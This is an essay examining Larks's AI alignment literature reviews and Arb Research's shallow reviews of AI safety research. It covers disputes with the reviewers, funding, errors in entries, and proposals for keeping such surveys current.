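The last answer is 500 times higher than Eli's, and a reasonable person could make any of the guesses behind it. Eli described the original numbers as off the cuff, and they are most useful for pinpointing disagreements. For example, an Ought co-founder had explained in a comment on Larks's 2021 review that Elicit was partly a test of whether breaking a task into steps could keep up with end-to-end training. Ought's work could therefore provide evidence about the 10%, but much less about the other two numbers.

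Quoting only the 0.003% estimate would also misrepresent Eli's view of Ought. Eli thought even this small chance might be worth $17 million to $167 million, given a 50% risk of an AI catastrophe. The estimate also leaves out Ought's other aim, helping alignment and governance researchers reason better, and Eli was fairly optimistic about that. Eli had worked at Ought and disclosed this in the entry.

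#### When the people described reply

Several groups corrected Thomas and Eli's descriptions. Thomas updated the DeepMind entry after a comment from Rohin Shah, who works there, and replaced the description of FAR with one by Adam Gleave, a member of its board. Owen Cotton-Barratt explained that Truthful AI, a project to stop AI systems from lying, was meant to make society better at handling problems like alignment, not to solve the hard part of alignment itself.

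The opinions were not always updated when the descriptions were corrected. After Jesse Clifton's comment, Thomas added that the Center on Long-Term Risk also worked on AI forecasting and on risks from malevolent people, but the opinion underneath still discusses only extreme future suffering and abstract theory. An update note on an entry is therefore a reason to check whether the opinion still fits the description.

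#### Disagreeing with Larks

Larks's judgements depended on a view of how the field makes progress. In the 2020 review, Larks described a "flywheel" in which researchers attract new people by identifying interesting problems, then attract more through the prestige of solving them, and the cycle repeats. Alex Flint replied in *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review* that this was "completely wrong". Flint thought growth would by default make deep work harder, just as it gets harder to do important things in a large company or a sprawling codebase, because most people find it difficult to ignore the noise around them.

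A commenter, Linda, doubted the comparison with a company. Someone at MIRI had told her that he mostly didn't read other people's work, and she thought the pressure to publish was a bigger obstacle for academics. Flint then clarified that the worry was about attracting people with prestige, and that anyone who really wanted to help should get support.

The narrower claim is more convincing. A programmer has to deal with bad code that a program relies on, but a researcher can usually leave a bad paper unread. Prestige, however, can change what people choose to work on, including people already doing good work. The disagreement affects how much weight to give some of Larks's praise. In 2021, for instance, Larks thought one overview of open problems probably had little new content for readers of the review, but valued it as an accessible introduction for mainstream researchers. Flint would presumably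 have given it less credit for that.

Flint also questioned whether anyone can identify deep research quickly. Even years later, it is hard to say which papers from 2012 advanced the field. Flint still approved of Larks's method of reading the papers and forming an opinion instead of counting them. But an annual review has to judge papers within months of publication, so its verdicts on them should carry less weight than its descriptions.

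A smaller dispute concerned Larks's long-standing preference against organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area. A commenter on the 2021 review mentioned two arguments for it, that the area is expensive and that people there reason badly, and suggested comparing similar organisations in different places instead. Larks replied that there were too few organisations for a good comparison, and that location matters only for things a reviewer can't observe directly. Larks also thought, without having checked, that Bay Area groups had received more support from Larks than other groups had. This reply defends the reviews well but the preference only weakly, because if a reviewer can learn most of what matters from an organisation's papers, there is little reason to mark it down for its location.

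#### Conflicts of interest

Larks used to have strict standards about conflicts of interest, but by 2021 had many conflicts and could not disclose them all because of another ethical obligation. Larks therefore told readers to assume a possible conflict with every organisation in the review. This was honest, but readers still can't tell which entries to discount. They can only check Larks's reasons against the papers.

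The shallow reviews have less room for favouritism because they don't rate anyone. Still, Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* confirms the grant towards the 2024 edition, which names Open Philanthropy as a funder in many entries. Neel Nanda also helped fund that edition and appears in it. The reviewers got comments on the 2025 edition from Nanda, Owain Evans and other researchers whose work it covers. Asking such people is the best way to catch mistakes, but they are unlikely to notice a missing area if they have never come across it either.

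#### The case for a more opinionated survey

Some readers wanted a survey with much stronger opinions. One commenter on the 2023 review proposed choosing a single view of the alignment problem and describing every agenda in terms of it, including the assumptions each one depends on. The commenter accepted that this would be less impartial and would cover some agendas in much more depth than others. But it could help researchers who think about alignment differently to translate each other's ideas and work out which questions they would have to settle to agree. The commenter thought people often can't tell whether they disagree or are just talking about different things.

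This is a strong argument, because a list of 70 agendas, each with its own theory of change, doesn't show which of them contradict each other. But another commenter who had written about three opinionated assessments of other people's agendas spent around 100 hours on each just to explain the disagreement clearly. At that rate, 70 agendas would take 7,000 hours, or about three and a half years of full-time work, and many of the agendas would have changed by the end. It would be more realistic to use a shallow review to choose five or six agendas that aim at the same problem, and then compare those.

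## Keeping a survey accurate and up to date

### The work and who pays for it

By 2021, collecting information was taking time away from analysis, and Larks was looking for a research assistant. In August 2022 Larks announced that the series of reviews would stop after six years, so that someone else could take over if they wanted to. The first reason was that the reviews took a lot of time and Larks was busy. Other reasons were conflicts of interest and the reviews' declining value to small donors. Larks had also written them partly to stay involved in the community, and no longer needed them for that.

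One reply suggested a research assistant, which Larks had already thought of. An assistant could have gathered the papers and chased organisations for their budgets, but Larks would still have had to read the papers to judge them.

Larks later described the reviews as "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and said it was never clear how many people they helped. The reviews got a lot of upvotes, but so did posts that took far less effort. Some donors said, sometimes years later, that the reviews had influenced them, but they usually didn't say how much. The highlight was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, which Larks also heard about long afterwards. Austin Chen of Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, offered to pay for the old reviews or commission new ones for 2022 and 2023, but no new editions followed. Readers who want a survey to continue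 should probably tell its author what they used it for.

The shallow reviews spread the work over a team. The 2025 edition has 74 entries on research agendas and seven on companies, counting "China" and "Other labs" as one each. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, so the minimum is:

$$(74 + 7) \times 2 = 162 \text{ hours}$$

That is about four weeks of full-time work. The estimate probably leaves out most of the searching and sorting, and the 6,000-word editorial that Gavin published separately, and it certainly leaves out the outside reviewers' time. If the ten friends spent two hours each on the draft and the 50 researchers 15 minutes each, they added about 32 hours.

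Two hours is very little for some of these entries. The one on red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to find their weaknesses, has 57 links, which leaves about two minutes for each. The commenter who spent around 100 hours explaining a disagreement with one agenda could not, at that rate, have covered two agendas in the time it took to write all 81 entries. Readers of a shallow review should expect the reviewers to have found the right papers, but not to have understood them all.

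Gavin and Stag wrote the 2023 edition for nothing, after failing to get anyone to pay for it retroactively. For 2024, Leech offered donors three versions:

| Price | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $8,000 | 80 hours of work: skim everything, keep the old taxonomy and rely on comments for corrections |
| $13,000 | Much more checking of details, and more editorial and synthesis |
| $17,000 | A section on academics and other outsiders, and a glossy report for policy people |

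The cheapest version works out at $100 an hour. At that rate, the entries in the 2025 edition alone would have cost about $16,000.

Neel Nanda helped fund the $8,000 version. He expected it to have more errors than the others, but thought commenters would find most of them and that even the expensive versions would have some. Donors had given about $10,000 by the time Open Philanthropy came across the project and added $5,000. Open Philanthropy counted this as capacity building, its term for work that brings people into a field and supports them there. A private donor then offered to cover the rest, and Leech asked people to stop sending money. Another $10,000 arrived later, partly for the 2025 edition, which Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name) also helped fund.

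Money therefore no longer seems to be the main obstacle. Getting the people described to check their entries is harder. Leech hoped that more than half of those covered in 2024 would sign off on their entries. In the published review, technicalities and colleagues thanked 14 people for comments but gave no sign-off rate.

### How entries go wrong

In 2023 the reviewers listed $68,000 in funding for a researcher who had never received a grant. The researcher commented that they still had no money, and suggested that the reviewers had confused them with someone else. A donor who believed the entry might have decided that the researcher didn't need help.

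The same edition listed a comment by Nate Soares as a critique of Open Agency Architecture, a plan for building safe AI. A reader pointed out that Soares was only summarising the plan, and had said so. The 2024 edition listed the comment again, this time as a critique of guaranteed safe AI, and the reader's correction had to be posted again. The 2024 team had started from the previous year's list, which saves a lot of time but preserves any mistake that nobody has fixed. Reading readers' comments on the previous edition before starting a new one would take an hour or two and catch many of these mistakes.

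Other errors were minor. Readers of the 2024 edition found a link to a critique that its author had apparently deleted, and noticed that the spreadsheet listed the Center for AI Safety twice, once under its full name and once as CAIS. A duplicate like that hardly matters to someone looking up the organisation, but it inflates any total obtained by counting rows.

The 2025 edition listed three papers in its entry for AE Studio, a company that looks for promising alignment ideas that others have overlooked. According to a comment from AE Studio, the links led to its real work, but the titles, such as "Learning Representations of Alignment", did not exist. The entry also included an invented critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", with a placeholder instead of a web address. The commenter thought a language model had made these up and wondered how many other sections had the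 same problem.

Arb Research wrote that it had limited language models to "one simple task at a time" and watched the results closely. The models filtered and sorted the links, extracted details such as titles from web pages, and did the final formatting. When a reader asked how much of the post AI had written, Arb Research replied that its team had written all of it.

That may be true of the prose, but it doesn't explain the AE Studio entry. A model copying details from real pages shouldn't produce a critique that doesn't exist. It could have done so if someone had asked it to write the whole entry, or if it had filled in an empty field while formatting. The reviewers corrected the three titles and removed the critique, but they don't seem to have explained publicly what went wrong.

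Some errors lasted much longer. In July 2026 the entry on synthetic data still listed Said Boulite as lead author on a paper about inoculation prompting and Zhun Mou as lead author on one about model collapse. The actual lead authors are Nevan Wichers and Rylan Schaeffer, respectively, and both appear in the entry's list of names. That list includes none of the people the entry credits with its eight papers. Perhaps a script took the names from the wrong papers.

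The entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" also have the same ten names and estimate of 30–60 FTEs. The reviewers split and merged many agendas while writing, so they may have divided one entry and forgotten to update the two new ones.

Readers should be more careful with entries on broad agendas, which are more likely to keep their mistakes than entries on a single organization. AE Studio's staff had an obvious reason to read the entry about AE Studio, but nobody in particular is responsible for synthetic data. Anyone citing a paper from one of these reviews should open the link and copy the title and authors from the paper itself.

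### How a survey goes stale

In 2023 Gavin wrote that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field. He made an exception for very broad categories, such as work on how an AI system represents the world, and guessed that a couple of the 2023 agendas would still be around in 2028. If agendas turn over every five years at a steady rate, about a fifth of a survey would be out of date after one year, or about 15 agendas in the 2025 edition.

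Turnover since then looks slower. Activation engineering, natural abstractions, mild optimisation and Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda all have entries in both the 2023 and 2025 editions. But two years is too short to test a claim about five, and a heading can stay the same when everything under it has changed. Mild optimisation means getting an AI system to settle for a good enough result instead of maximising. In 2024 its entry named Jobst Heitzig, Simon Fischer and Jessica Taylor, none of whom is a credited author of the four outputs listed in 2025. Those outputs are a paper led by Sebastian Farquhar of Google DeepMind and three pieces that Roland Pihlakas wrote or co-wrote.

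An old survey also omits research that began after it was published. Emergent misalignment was new in 2025, so a newcomer relying on the 2024 edition wouldn't have known to look for it.

Names and jobs change even faster than agendas. The researcher behind "Altair agent foundations" told the 2024 reviewers that the project was now called Dovetail, but the new name was not yet public. In 2025 the reviewers called the same funder "Open Philanthropy" in some entries and "Coefficient Giving" in others, so a search for either name misses some of the work it supports.

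Recording less can slow the rate at which a survey goes out of date. Arb Research stopped collating public funding figures for its review in 2025, after including them in the two previous editions. The review is less useful to donors without them, but the figures had gaps and mistakes, so they were probably the right field to drop.

### Ways to keep a survey current

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought posts like the 2023 review should come out every few months. Rewriting all 81 entries every quarter would take almost 650 hours a year at the 2025 pace, so people have suggested several arrangements that would take less time. The hours below are rough estimates.

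| Approach | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Annual edition | At least 162 hours in 2025 | Already dated by the time the next one appears, and ends when the authors get tired |
| Researchers maintain their own entries | 148 hours a year if one person per agenda spends half an hour each quarter | People may flatter their own work, or forget to update it |
| Wiki | Little to set up, but constant moderation | Hard to agree on what belongs |
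| Public repository where anyone can propose changes | Someone has to review every proposal | Awkward for people who don't use such tools |
| Continuous updating by the survey's authors | Checking by hand all year round | Errors by language models can appear before anyone notices them |

The wiki's proposer, responding to the 2023 edition, wanted the people described to provide versions they endorsed, but admitted that it would be hard to keep out illegitimate work. The proposer suggested letting researchers describe their projects in comments, which other people would vote up or down. This would favour projects that are popular on the forum, which is already a problem with the surveys. LessWrong has wiki software, but someone familiar with the site's plans said it was unclear how to get readers to notice the pages.

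Another commenter proposed a separate document for each agenda, owned by a researcher who works on it. A maintainer would remind owners to update their documents and find a new owner when necessary. This is the most promising of the proposals because it makes someone responsible for entries whose owners have lost interest. The maintainer would also have to ask directly whether a project had ended.

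A reader commenting on the 2024 edition asked for a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share files and suggest changes to each other's work. The reviewers published one with the 2025 edition. It makes their data easy to inspect and reuse, but it stays current only if somebody keeps reviewing changes and adding new work.

Continuous updating would also need a more stable taxonomy. Arb Research described the 2025 categories as specific to that year. A team can rearrange categories between annual editions, but if it kept moving entries during the year, readers would struggle to find them again. The reviewers also estimated that the field is growing by 20% a year. At that rate, a list of 800 links would reach about 1,660 in four years. They expect that making the list by hand will eventually stop being sensible, even with help from language models.

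Researchers may also start to optimise for how they appear in a survey. If newcomers and funders use it to decide what to join or support, researchers have a reason to split one project into several outputs, or to claim that a project addresses more of the orthodox problems than it does. One reader called the 2023 edition "a rare moment of clarity", partly because they expected later editions to be under this pressure.

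There is little sign of this so far. Researchers do ask the reviewers to add their work, but most of their other requests are ordinary corrections, and the researcher behind Dovetail asked for a more modest description. The pressure will grow if the surveys become more influential, and it is strongest when people write their own entries. A sensible compromise would be to let researchers update names, links and dates, while an editor handles the summary, the orthodox problems and the choice of critiques.

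The real-time version that the 2025 reviewers were considering does not seem to have appeared by December 2026. Someone had offered to help and suggested keeping alumni of the PIBBSS research fellowship on standby to add material. The reviewers said they would talk about it "once we've recovered".

Neighbouring fields have made more progress in keeping such resources up to date. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a survey of unsolved problems in managing the risks of the most advanced AI systems, has an online repository meant to be updated after publication. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University regularly adds to AGORA, a dataset of AI laws and policies. According to its *Documentation*, ETO uses machine learning to draft the summaries and adds them to the dataset, with a prominent warning, before a person has reviewed them.

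The shallow reviews could copy this with almost no extra work by marking every title, author and link as unchecked until somebody has opened the page. Readers would then have had a warning about AE Studio's three papers, and the reviewers a list of what was left to check.
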